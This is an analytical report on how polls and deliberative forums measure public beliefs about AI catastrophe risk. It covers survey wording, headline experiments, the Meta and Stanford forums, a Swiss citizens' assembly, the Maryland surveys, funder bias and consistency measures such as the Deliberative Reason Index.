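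Log-odds have practical drawbacks, though. An answer of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so researchers must either drop such answers or replace them with a small number, and that choice can largely determine the average. Using log-odds also requires precise answers when probabilities are small. The lowest Harvard range covers everything under 5%, including the superforecasters' 0.38%, the experts' 3%, and both 2% and 1 in 30 million. If the tournament's graduates had used the Harvard scale in both surveys, their median answer might not have changed. Pollsters should therefore let people give small numbers, and publish the full distribution of answers so that readers can calculate the change in either unit.

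### "Unimpeded" development and disempowerment

Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. The Harvard audience's median was in the 40–60% range even before the talk. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference. But the audience also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, had seen more than two years of further AI progress, and answered a question with the added condition that companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

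Such a condition can matter a great deal. A person who expects governments to step in may put the overall risk well below the risk she would see without them:

overall risk = P(unimpeded) × risk if unimpeded + P(impeded) × risk if impeded

Suppose a respondent puts the risk at 50% if companies go unimpeded and 10% if governments intervene, and thinks the two equally likely. Her overall figure is 30%. Then an expert on regulation convinces her that there is an 80% chance of intervention. Her overall figure falls to 18%, but her answer to the Harvard question, which assumes that companies go unimpeded, remains 50%. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, some worried experts lowered their estimates because of growing public and political attention, and the Harvard question would not have measured that change either.

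The condition is still useful for policy because it has participants estimate something close to the risk if AI development continues. The organisers could also ask for the risk if development stops and, separately, how likely governments are to act. If participants' overall estimates fell, the organisers could then tell whether participants had become less afraid of AI or more hopeful that governments would act.

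Asking about extinction and disempowerment together causes a different problem. Imagine a participant who gives extinction a 10% chance and permanent disempowerment without extinction another 15%. In the first survey she notices only the word "extinction" and answers 10%. The briefing then explains what disempowerment would involve, and in the second survey she answers 25%. Her answer has moved up a range on the Harvard scale without her changing her mind about AI. Organisers should ask about the two outcomes separately, or define disempowerment before the first survey.

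### Experiments with headlines and other messages

The Harvard study can't separate the effect of what people heard from the effects of everything else about the evening. Experiments that randomly assign people to different messages can isolate that effect, although the messages are usually much shorter than a briefing.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines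 would differ in topic but not in style.

The main question was whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
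| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Five headlines were enough to make AI seem more capable of catastrophe, and there was no consistent sign of distraction. The drop of 0.42 in the second study was close to significant, but it did not reappear in the larger third study. The third study's unadjusted p-value implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so a slight distraction is possible but a serious one is unlikely.

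The result also depended on the answer scale. In the third study, the effect on answers about existential risk covered about 6% of the range on the five-point scale and 3% on the ten-point scale, and only the five-point result was significant after adjustment. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, but a person can think that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this and added separate questions about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact.

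The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Respondents rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about as highly as that of immediate harms or of AI's benefits. Few people can believe that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software. Respondents probably gave a high score to anything that sounded important, and the scale stopped at 10.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple form of the distraction argument. It points out that extinction warnings could still divert research funding or regulators' attention, which a survey of individuals can't detect. The individual result is more useful for a deliberative poll, because it means organisers can include extinction in a briefing without much fear that participants will stop caring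 about bias or job losses.

A message can also change beliefs without making anyone want to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which themes would mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They were looking for a campaign strategy, so they did not measure whether the messages changed anybody's estimate of the risk. If people do avoid thinking about extinction, some poll participants might give a low estimate to stop thinking about it. The headline experiments suggest that warnings still have some effect despite this reaction.

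None of these experiments shows which argument for AI risk is the most persuasive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* used a design that could. Field randomly assigned each AI expert in the survey one of four texts: a summary of fears about AI by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that concentrates on other technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; or, as a baseline, a *Wired* article about AI that didn't discuss extinction. With 111 experts split four ways, two groups would have to differ by about half a standard deviation for the difference to be significant. A poll of the public could recruit enough people to detect much smaller differences, and could add texts by sceptics. The neutral article is worth copying, because if the control group read nothing,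 we couldn't tell whether the other groups responded to the argument or merely to having read something about AI.

By late 2026 it had become harder to find people who had not already heard a message about AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues noted in November 2025 that few people searched online for "AI extinction". In September 2026, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Many participants in a new poll would therefore have heard an expert's estimate before the first survey. Organisers could ask them which figures they have heard and from whom. Otherwise, a participant who answers 10% both before and after the briefing might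 have weighed the arguments and kept her view, or might be repeating a number she saw online.

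## What deliberations on AI have found

People in about a dozen countries have taken part in deliberations on AI, but organisers have almost never asked them whether it could cause a catastrophe. Most events have dealt with products, such as chatbots and smart glasses, or with the algorithms that employers, insurers and government agencies use to make decisions about people. The closest thing to a briefing on the experts' dispute is a 2024 University of Maryland survey. Respondents read that experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, then said whether they supported a treaty, but the researchers didn't ask them how likely a catastrophe was.

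### Why participants tend to become more positive about AI

In the 2023 Meta Community Forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. It was the second of two online polls that Goyal and colleagues used to study how deliberation reorders opinions. As *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the forum was a standard deliberative poll. Meta and Stanford held similar forums on AI agents in 2024 and on AI glasses in 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared how many people in each forum thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

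| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

All ten figures went up, by 7.6 points on average. An earlier deliberative poll in Norway, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, found something similar. After deliberating, participants were more supportive of the government using AI to help resettle refugees, get people off welfare and into work, and decide on parole. The Norwegian poll had a control group, so news coverage and being asked the same questions again probably don't explain the change.

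The Meta forums had control groups too, but the table compares participants only with their own earlier answers. Some of the rise may come from people who had no opinion at first. In the 2025 forum, for example, support for letting governments decide how people use AI glasses in public rose from 31.6% to 38.9%. Opposition fell only from 48.8% to 46.4%, and the average score barely moved. The main change was a drop in "don't know" and missing answers, from 10.6% to 3.2%. If the same happened on the questions about AI's impact, fewer people changed their minds than the table suggests.

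Taking part may also change what people count as AI. In Turkey, the share of participants who said they had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% over the 2024 forum, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Some participants may have tried a chatbot between the two surveys, while others may have learned that something they already used was AI.

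In the United States, events outside the forums affected opinion more than whatever caused the rises during them. Before deliberating, 49.8% of American participants in 2023 were positive about AI's impact, compared with 38.2% in 2025. After deliberating, the figures were 54.4% and 47.2%, so the 2025 group ended slightly less positive than the 2023 group had started. (The lab's report gives the difference between the two final figures as 9.7 points, but it is 7.2.) The two groups discussed different products, so the comparison is rough.

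The 319 Americans in the 2025 forum became more positive about AI and also more supportive of some restrictions on it. Opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7% for AI glasses that would constantly process the wearer's surroundings and automatically choose what to record. Support for having no rules about wearing AI glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. People can find AI useful and still want to restrict it. The optimism questions covered only participants' everyday life, personal life and work, so someone who worries about extinction could answer all three positively.

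### Consumer law and AI agents

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national deliberation on AI regulation, with 202 participants from across the United States and 273 controls. Another 52 participants and 67 controls came from Colorado, whose Consumer AI Act supplied the proposals. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists the topics as AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of those who develop and use predictive systems. The act covers algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a flat, but not generative AI. The agenda therefore left out chatbots and gave participants no obvious opportunity to discuss machines more capable than people.

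The lab's summary names no funder and gives no figures for how opinions changed, but the sample sizes indicate how small an effect the poll could have detected. An effect had to reach about 0.45 points on a ten-point scale to be statistically significant in the national sample, as calculated earlier, and about 0.9 points in Colorado. The Colorado and national effects had to differ by a full point for the difference between them to be significant. So even if living under the act made Coloradans respond quite differently, the poll could easily have missed it.

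The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents followed in November. An AI agent plans and acts on a user's behalf, for example by making a purchase. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal worked on the forum with the lab, and 503 people in the United States and India took part. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them.

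Participants liked agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before acting. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI, and preferred an agent that asked about their cultural norms to one that guessed. Meta's summary and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describe these findings without percentages, so a reader can't tell from these two sources alone what share of participants wanted to approve an agent's actions, or whether they had wanted this before they deliberated.

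"High-risk" in this forum meant something like a mistaken payment or bad medical advice. Requiring approval for each action is a form of human control, but it concerns one user and one agent, and it assumes that the agent will wait for it. Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about, among other things, whether advanced systems would stay within such limits.

Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said that a second Industry-Wide Forum in 2026 would include more companies and have a broader scope. In August 2026, the lab's list of polls on technology still gave 2025 as the forum's only date.

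### A Swiss assembly that chose its own issues

The 40 members of the Citizens' Assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland decided for themselves which issues mattered most, whereas the polls had fixed questionnaires. The assembly met for four days in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and co-funded it with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in citizens' assemblies, designed and ran the sessions.

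EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and 734 people answered a survey about AI. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend, about 2.5% of everyone invited. The organisers drew the assembly's 40 members from this group by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and politics. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the right, which the weighting partly corrected.

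The survey included a question about loss of control. It found that 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. That was more than worried about job losses (59%) or biased decisions (50%), but fewer than worried about hacking and other malicious uses (81%) or deepfakes and disinformation (77%). When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, about 40% picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. (The centre reports this as 21.3% of all answers, but most people gave two.)

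Uncontrollable AI is much less prominent in what the assembly produced. Members chose five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human creations from AI ones, and responsible use. Their 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI destroys jobs, a label for works made by people and a task force on cybercrime. None is about losing control of advanced AI. The preamble calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", but no proposal specifies those limits.

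The briefing may be one reason. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, gave the introductory talk, which covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Two members of the Swiss parliament, from the Centre party and the Greens, then discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. The published programme lists no debate between experts who disagree about catastrophic risk.

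There are other explanations. Survey respondents were asked how much uncontrollable AI worried them, while assembly members had to raise the subject themselves. The members may also have thought that Switzerland could do little about systems built in California or China, and preferred to spend their four days on things the Swiss government could change. We can't tell which explanation is right, because nobody gave a similar group a briefing that covered the danger.

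Like the participants in the Meta forums, the members ended up more favourable to AI. In an exit survey that 39 of them completed, the average shift was statistically significant, although there was no control group. They thought the organisers had been neutral, giving EPFL 9.8 out of 11. Yet in one proposal they asked for long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They may well have reached this view on their own, since 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. But EPFL had also supplied the main speaker, and a university with an AI programme has something to gain from a deliberation on AI, just as a company does.

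### The Maryland surveys

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people individually. Respondents read background information online, rate arguments for and against a proposal, and give their recommendation. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,610 registered voters in February 2024, after experts on each side of the debate had reviewed the whole text.

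Towards the end, respondents read that some AI experts feared highly autonomous systems could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, while others considered these fears unrealistic and without evidence. They also read that more than half of the experts in a recent survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction. The proposal was a treaty requiring large-scale AI systems to have a reliable off switch and protection against hacking, with an international agency to inspect them. After rating one argument on each side, 77% of respondents favoured the treaty (71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats).

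This is the only one of these exercises in which people read that experts disagree about extinction before making a decision about it. The briefing's wording was fairly balanced, but the only probability it gave was 5%, so respondents couldn't tell that many experts would put the risk much lower or much higher. Kull and colleagues also didn't ask about the treaty before the briefing or survey a control group, so they couldn't measure what the briefing changed. The 77% doesn't measure belief in catastrophe either, because respondents had also read about hacking and misuse and could support the treaty for those reasons without considering extinction.

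The next survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), left out the extinction figure. Its 1,202 adult respondents again read that some experts feared uncontrollable AI and others thought the concern exaggerated. The introduction said the survey would return to such long-term concerns, but the only international proposal that followed was a treaty banning weapons that choose when to fire, which 74% supported.

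In 2025, respondents rated arguments for and against making companies pass a test before selling AI that makes important decisions. The first argument in favour was convincing to 83% of them and the first argument against to 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. Respondents may have read with an open mind, or many may call any reasonable-sounding paragraph convincing, in which case their ratings are weak evidence of how hard they thought.

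In 2026 the Program for Public Consultation surveyed people in 11 states and 28 congressional districts with competitive elections. *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports that 19,564 adults answered the questions on AI, and that between 70% and 84% in each place favoured a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. The announcement describes the programme's usual method, in which respondents "are informed about and deliberate on" policies, so a reader could reasonably take the results for informed opinion.

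The Ohio and national questionnaires in the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show that respondents saw a short introduction about whether to regulate AI, then a list of proposals to favour or oppose, with no arguments on either side. The one-sentence treaty question didn't explain what a large-scale AI program was, what the treaty would require or why anyone wanted one. None of the published AI questions mentioned experts, loss of control or extinction.

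Even so, the national results in 2026 were close to those from the briefed surveys.

| Proposal | 2024, briefed | 2025, briefed | 2026, not briefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for new AI that makes important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
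| New federal agency for AI | 74% | Not asked | 80% |
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |
| Treaty regulating large-scale AI | 77% | Not asked | 77% |

No figure for 2026 is more than six points from an earlier one, and the two briefed surveys differ from each other by up to seven. Perhaps the briefings hardly mattered, because most people want AI regulated whether or not they have read the arguments. That would fit the result for the video in Tanzania. But the surveys took place up to two years apart, the 2024 sample included only registered voters, and the proposals had become shorter and vaguer. A briefing that lowered support could also have cancelled out a rise in public demand for regulation. To measure the briefing's effect, the programme would need to give it to a random half of one sample.

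The choice of questions also makes the agreement between parties look more impressive than it is. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that its researchers picked policies that had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys of briefed respondents, so most were likely to win it again. The 2026 results are good evidence that support for these policies extends to closely contested districts, but they can't show how often Democrats and Republicans agree about AI in general.

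### Company sponsorship

Meta, which sells AI chatbots and glasses, has helped organise nearly all of the multinational polls on AI. An obvious objection is that it could bias the results by influencing the questions. In the 2025 forum on glasses, participants judged three ways for the glasses to record what the wearer sees: continuously, after asking permission, or only on command. They could oppose all three, but each assumes that people will be wearing the glasses. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the 2024 forum asked how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". The answers can help a company make agents popular, but they are very weak evidence of whether people want more powerful ones.

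Participants would also have found it hard to widen the agenda. Before the forum on glasses, 56.5% of participants used a chatbot that could answer questions only about the briefing materials. It could have answered a question about extinction only if the briefing covered the subject.

The organisers have several safeguards. Stanford's lab guides the design and publishes reports on the results. An advisory committee checked the briefing for the forum on glasses. The reviewers for the Industry-Wide Forum included academics in India and two American non-profits, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project. Some reviewers also answered participants' questions.

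These safeguards seem to work reasonably well against a slanted briefing. Participants did not give Meta an enthusiastic response to glasses that record without being prompted, and only 23.9% wanted companies to decide how people could use the glasses in public. But the safeguards do much less about the choice of subject. An expert who checks whether a briefing on AI agents is accurate and balanced has no particular reason to ask why the event is about agents rather than superintelligence.

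Supporters of company-backed forums reply that the alternative may be no consultation. Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues that companies are already deploying agents and so are setting the agents' limits by default. An article in Tech Policy Press adds that deliberation within the industry could greatly increase the scale of public input. These reasons for holding the forums are good, but they would be stronger if the companies had agreed to respond to the results, as decision makers had in the OECD's cases. Neither Meta's nor the lab's summary of the Industry-Wide Forum contains such a promise.

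Sponsorship would be a much bigger problem for a poll on catastrophe. A finding that users want to approve payments does a company little harm, whereas a finding that an informed public wants development to stop could end nearly all of its business. Even a scrupulous poll would be hard to believe if the result suited its funder, as when AI companies paid for a poll that found the public reassured, or a group campaigning for a pause paid for one that found it alarmed. Organisers could look for a funder with no stake in the answer. If they can't find one, they could take money from both camps and have each approve the questionnaire as well as the briefing.

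### What organisers have left out

The table shows how each exercise dealt with the possibility of losing control of AI. Its entries for the deliberative polls are based on the polls' published topics.

| Exercise | What people learned about loss of control | What organisers asked about it |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland survey, 2024 | Experts disagree, and more than half see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | Support for a treaty |
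| Maryland survey, 2025 | Experts disagree | Nothing |
| Maryland surveys, 2026 | Nothing | Support for a treaty on "large-scale" AI, with no mention of control |
| Swiss survey, 2025 | No briefing | How much it worried people, and whether it should be a priority |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | Not in the published programme | Members chose their own issues |
| National deliberation on AI policies, 2025 | Not among the topics | Not among the topics |
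| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Not among the topics | Only users' control over their own agents |
| Meta forums, 2023–2025 | Not among the topics | Only users' control over their own devices or agents |
| Norwegian poll | Not among the topics | Not among the topics |

None of these exercises measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, before or after hearing from experts who disagreed. The other deliberations in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* have similarly practical subjects, such as using AI to protect the integrity of information in Taiwan. Organisers have good reasons to choose subjects like these. Governments and companies can act on the results, for example by passing a law on hiring algorithms or adding an approval button, and participants can draw on their own experience of applying for jobs or using a phone. Sponsors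 also tend to want answers they can use within a year or two.

The results on values probably apply best to questions about AI catastrophe. People in several countries wanted to stay in charge of what AI does for them, and tended to want this at least as much after deliberating. Someone who insists on approving an agent's purchases would presumably also object to AI systems that nobody can switch off. But her insistence doesn't show how much she would give up to prevent such systems, or how likely she thinks they are.

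The rise in optimism is the finding that applies least to catastrophe. Participants in the Meta forums became more positive about AI after spending hours on useful products with fixable drawbacks, while the audience at the Harvard event came to think human extinction more likely after spending an hour on it. Neither result shows what people would believe after hearing about both. If opinions mostly follow the subject of the briefing, a poll on catastrophe could make participants more worried simply because they spent a weekend on the subject, even if the experts were balanced. An organiser could test for this by randomly assigning some participants to an equally long briefing on AI's benefits instead, and asking everyone the same questions about catastrophe.

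## How to test whether the resulting views are informed

Suppose participants' median estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe rises from 5% to 12% over a weekend, while the control group's stays at 5%. The event has changed people's minds, but propaganda would have done that too. Such changes are also very common. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that participants' answers moved significantly on 66 of 72 propositions in the 2021 climate poll. To call 12% an informed estimate, the organisers need evidence that it is better founded than 5%, but they have no known right answer to compare it with.

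One approach is to judge only the procedure, as Hewitt and colleagues do when they use deliberative polls as a standard for the influence of chatbots. They argue that people who disagree about where opinion ought to move can still agree that discussion and balanced information are a legitimate way to move it. For AI catastrophe this argument is nearly circular, because people will dispute whether the briefing was balanced. Organisers also need tests that a badly briefed group could fail.

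### Factual quizzes

The simplest test is to ask factual questions before and after the event. Scores need correcting for guessing. If each question has four possible answers, a person who knows nothing will get 25% right, so a group score of 40% means only about 20% know the answer. If the score rises to 55% after the event, the share who know the answer has doubled to about 40%.

A quiz works well for testing knowledge of settled facts, but these are a small part of the dispute about AI, so a participant could get full marks and be no closer to knowing whether Yampolskiy or LeCun is right. A booklet can also be one-sided even if every statement in it is true. If the organisers take their questions from the booklet, readers of a one-sided booklet will improve as much as readers of a fair one.

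Both camps should write test questions, including some about the dispute itself, such as what share of AI researchers put the risk at 1% or less. In a harder test, participants would write a short case for each side, and supporters of that side would try to tell these cases from ones written by their own colleagues. This works even when experts disagree, because it requires agreement only about what each side thinks.

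### Statistical models of a fully informed public

Another approach is to predict what people would think if they knew more. In *Uninformed votes*, Larry Bartels (1996) used surveys from six US presidential elections to estimate how vote choice varied with political knowledge among people with similar social and demographic characteristics. He then predicted how each person would have voted with the highest level of knowledge.

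The average voter's predicted probability of voting for a candidate differed from the actual one by about ten percentage points. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters. This is evidence against the view that shortcuts and cancelling errors make ignorance harmless.

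Scott Althaus, another political scientist, applied similar models to opinions on policy. Martin Gilens objected that general political knowledge is a poor substitute for knowing the facts about a particular policy. In his survey experiment, people who learned that crime had fallen were less supportive of increasing prison spending. Specific facts had the largest effect on people who already knew a lot about politics, so even the "fully informed" voters in these models may lack facts that would change their minds.

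For AI, the choice of quiz could determine the prediction. In Severin Field's survey, experts who were more familiar with safety research were also more worried. A model that measured knowledge with a quiz on safety research would therefore probably predict a more worried public, even if people read the research because they were already worried. A quiz on building commercial software could give a different prediction with the same flaw, since people's views may also have led them to learn that subject.

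Even with a perfect quiz, the model would be a poor test when experts disagree. It assumes that the people with the highest scores show how knowledge affects opinion. On AI, the people who know the most disagree enormously, and the model would report their average as the view of an informed public.

### Consistency between reasons and conclusions

An informed person's conclusions should follow from her reasons. Organisers can check this by asking for the probability of each step towards extinction as well as the overall probability. Suppose a participant gives powerful AI by 2100 a 90% chance, and then gives dangerous goals 40%, society's failure to stop the AI 30%, and the AI's ability to kill everyone 20%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. Her answers imply

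0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.2%

If she also says extinction is 20% likely, she needs to change one of her estimates or name another route to extinction. The check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But the two imaginary experts from earlier, who put extinction at 25% and 0.09%, would both pass it.

In *How Deliberation Happens* (2023), Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues measure consistency across a whole group. They argue that people who deliberate well need not agree about what to do, but should come to share an understanding of which considerations matter and what follows from them. The more similarly two people see the issue, the more similar their policy preferences should then be. The Deliberative Reason Index measures how closely a group fits this pattern.

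They calculate it as follows:

1. Each participant privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, from "most agree" to "most disagree". These are the considerations. In a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, one was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging the coral reefs.
2. Each participant ranks a short list of policies. The Daintree jurors had five, from surfacing the road to closing it.
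3. For every pair of participants, the researchers correlate the two people's ratings of the considerations, and separately their rankings of the policies. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.
4. They plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations on one axis and agreement on preferences on the other. Pairs whose two correlations match lie on the diagonal, and the researchers measure how far each pair is from it.
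5. They average the distances and convert the result to a score.

If *c* is a pair's correlation on considerations and *p* its correlation on preferences, the distance from the diagonal is |*c* − *p*|/√2. The formula that Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives for the index is equivalent to

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs)

A group in which every pair lies on the diagonal scores 1, and most real groups score between 0 and 1.

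Suppose three people spend a weekend discussing AI. Erin and Farid think people may lose control of it, and Grace doesn't. Erin wants development to stop. Farid has never connected his worries with policy, and at first he ranks the policies much as Grace does. During the weekend he makes the connection, while Erin and Grace keep their views.

| Pair | Considerations, before and after | Preferences before | Preferences after |
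|---|---|---|---|
| Erin and Farid | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Erin and Grace | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Farid and Grace | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

The average gap between the two correlations falls from 0.97 to 0.1, and the index rises from −0.93 to 0.80. Grace still disagrees with the other two as strongly as before, so the group has become more consistent without reaching a consensus.

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, and 11 of these rises were significant at the 5% level. On average, deliberation added 0.113 to the index. The table gives some of the scores from *How Deliberation Happens*.

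| Group | People included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daintree road jury | 12 | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, briefed on how to deliberate | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, wrote own rules and had mindfulness training | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, control group | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Genome editing jury | 17 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing, control group | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 52 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

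Subtracting the control group's change gives effects of 0.31 and 0.36 in Uppsala but only 0.11 for genome editing. Much of the Uppsala effects comes from the control group's fall of 0.12, which is unlikely to happen every time, so the true effects there may be smaller.

Scores rose more when participants began with group building, which meant spending time building trust and agreeing on how to talk to each other. Each step up a five-level scale of group building was associated with an extra rise of 0.076. Complex issues lowered scores unless group building was strong. An AI poll would be about as complex as any of these forums, so it would be sensible to let participants write their own ground rules before the first expert speaks.

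The index has a serious weakness as a test of whether people are informed, because a group can be consistent and wrong. If every participant accepted LeCun's whole account of AI, or every participant accepted Yampolskiy's, and ranked the policies accordingly, the group would score close to 1. Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately avoid judging the content of people's conclusions. They concede that participants could raise the score by unconsciously adopting an expert's framework. But they think this is unlikely when speakers disagree, and they found no sign of it in their forums.

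The score can also rise when dissenters drop out. In one climate forum, the firmest sceptics left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the index then improved. An AI poll might score very well if all the sceptics walked out. Organisers should report who dropped out, and calculate the index with and without their earlier answers.

If the list of statements omits a consideration that some participants care about, their preferences will look inconsistent when they aren't, as *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) warns. *Deliberative Reason Index* (Niemeyer and Veri, 2022) recommends a series of pilot tests to prevent this. For AI, the pilots should include people from both camps, plus someone who, like Heidy Khlaaf, rejects the terms of the debate.

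Finally, a score above zero may mean very little. Two correlations that are both close to zero are also close to each other, so people who answer at random can look consistent. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) simulated random answers, which scored 0.39 in a group of 30 and 0.68 in a group of 100. It correlated each statement with each policy across respondents. For the pairwise index described above, the score from random answers depends on the number of statements and policies, not the number of respondents. With 30 statements and five policies, it would be about 0.1.

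Veri proposes giving less weight to pairs of correlations that are both below 0.2, which lowers the random score for a group of 100 to −0.09. (The printed formula shrinks the distance for such pairs, which would raise the score, so the simulations must have used a different formula.) Researchers can also compare a group with chance directly, using a test in Umbelino and Veri's (2026) software package *deliberr*. The test shuffles the data thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data.

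These measures of consistency are still more useful than checking whether people discussed the issue politely and gave reasons. Flechtner reviewed 1,980 simulated discussions, each between five language models, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models matched human deliberation in discussion quality, but their gains on the index were small and came mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones.

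### Changing the panel

An estimate that reflects the state of the evidence should not depend much on which qualified experts gave the briefing. Organisers can test this by randomly assigning participants to different expert panels, as suggested earlier for comparing meanings of balance, but here they must choose every panel under the same rule.

A simple lottery can produce unbalanced expert panels. If a quarter of researchers in the field put the risk at 1% or less, about 10% of eight-person panels drawn by lottery would include none of these sceptics, and about 11% would include at least four. Drawing separately from sceptics, worried experts and those in between would prevent this. Any remaining differences between panels would come from which arguments the experts chose and how well they put them.

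Suppose ten panels each brief 100 people, and individual estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Even if the panels were equally persuasive, chance would give the ten averages a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If the averages actually have a standard deviation of 6.5, then the choice of panel accounts for

√(6.5² − 2.5²) = 6 points

A poll that used only one of these panels could easily be 12 points away from the average over all possible panels, no matter how many citizens took part. The usual margin of error covers only the choice of citizens, so organisers should also publish one for the choice of panel.

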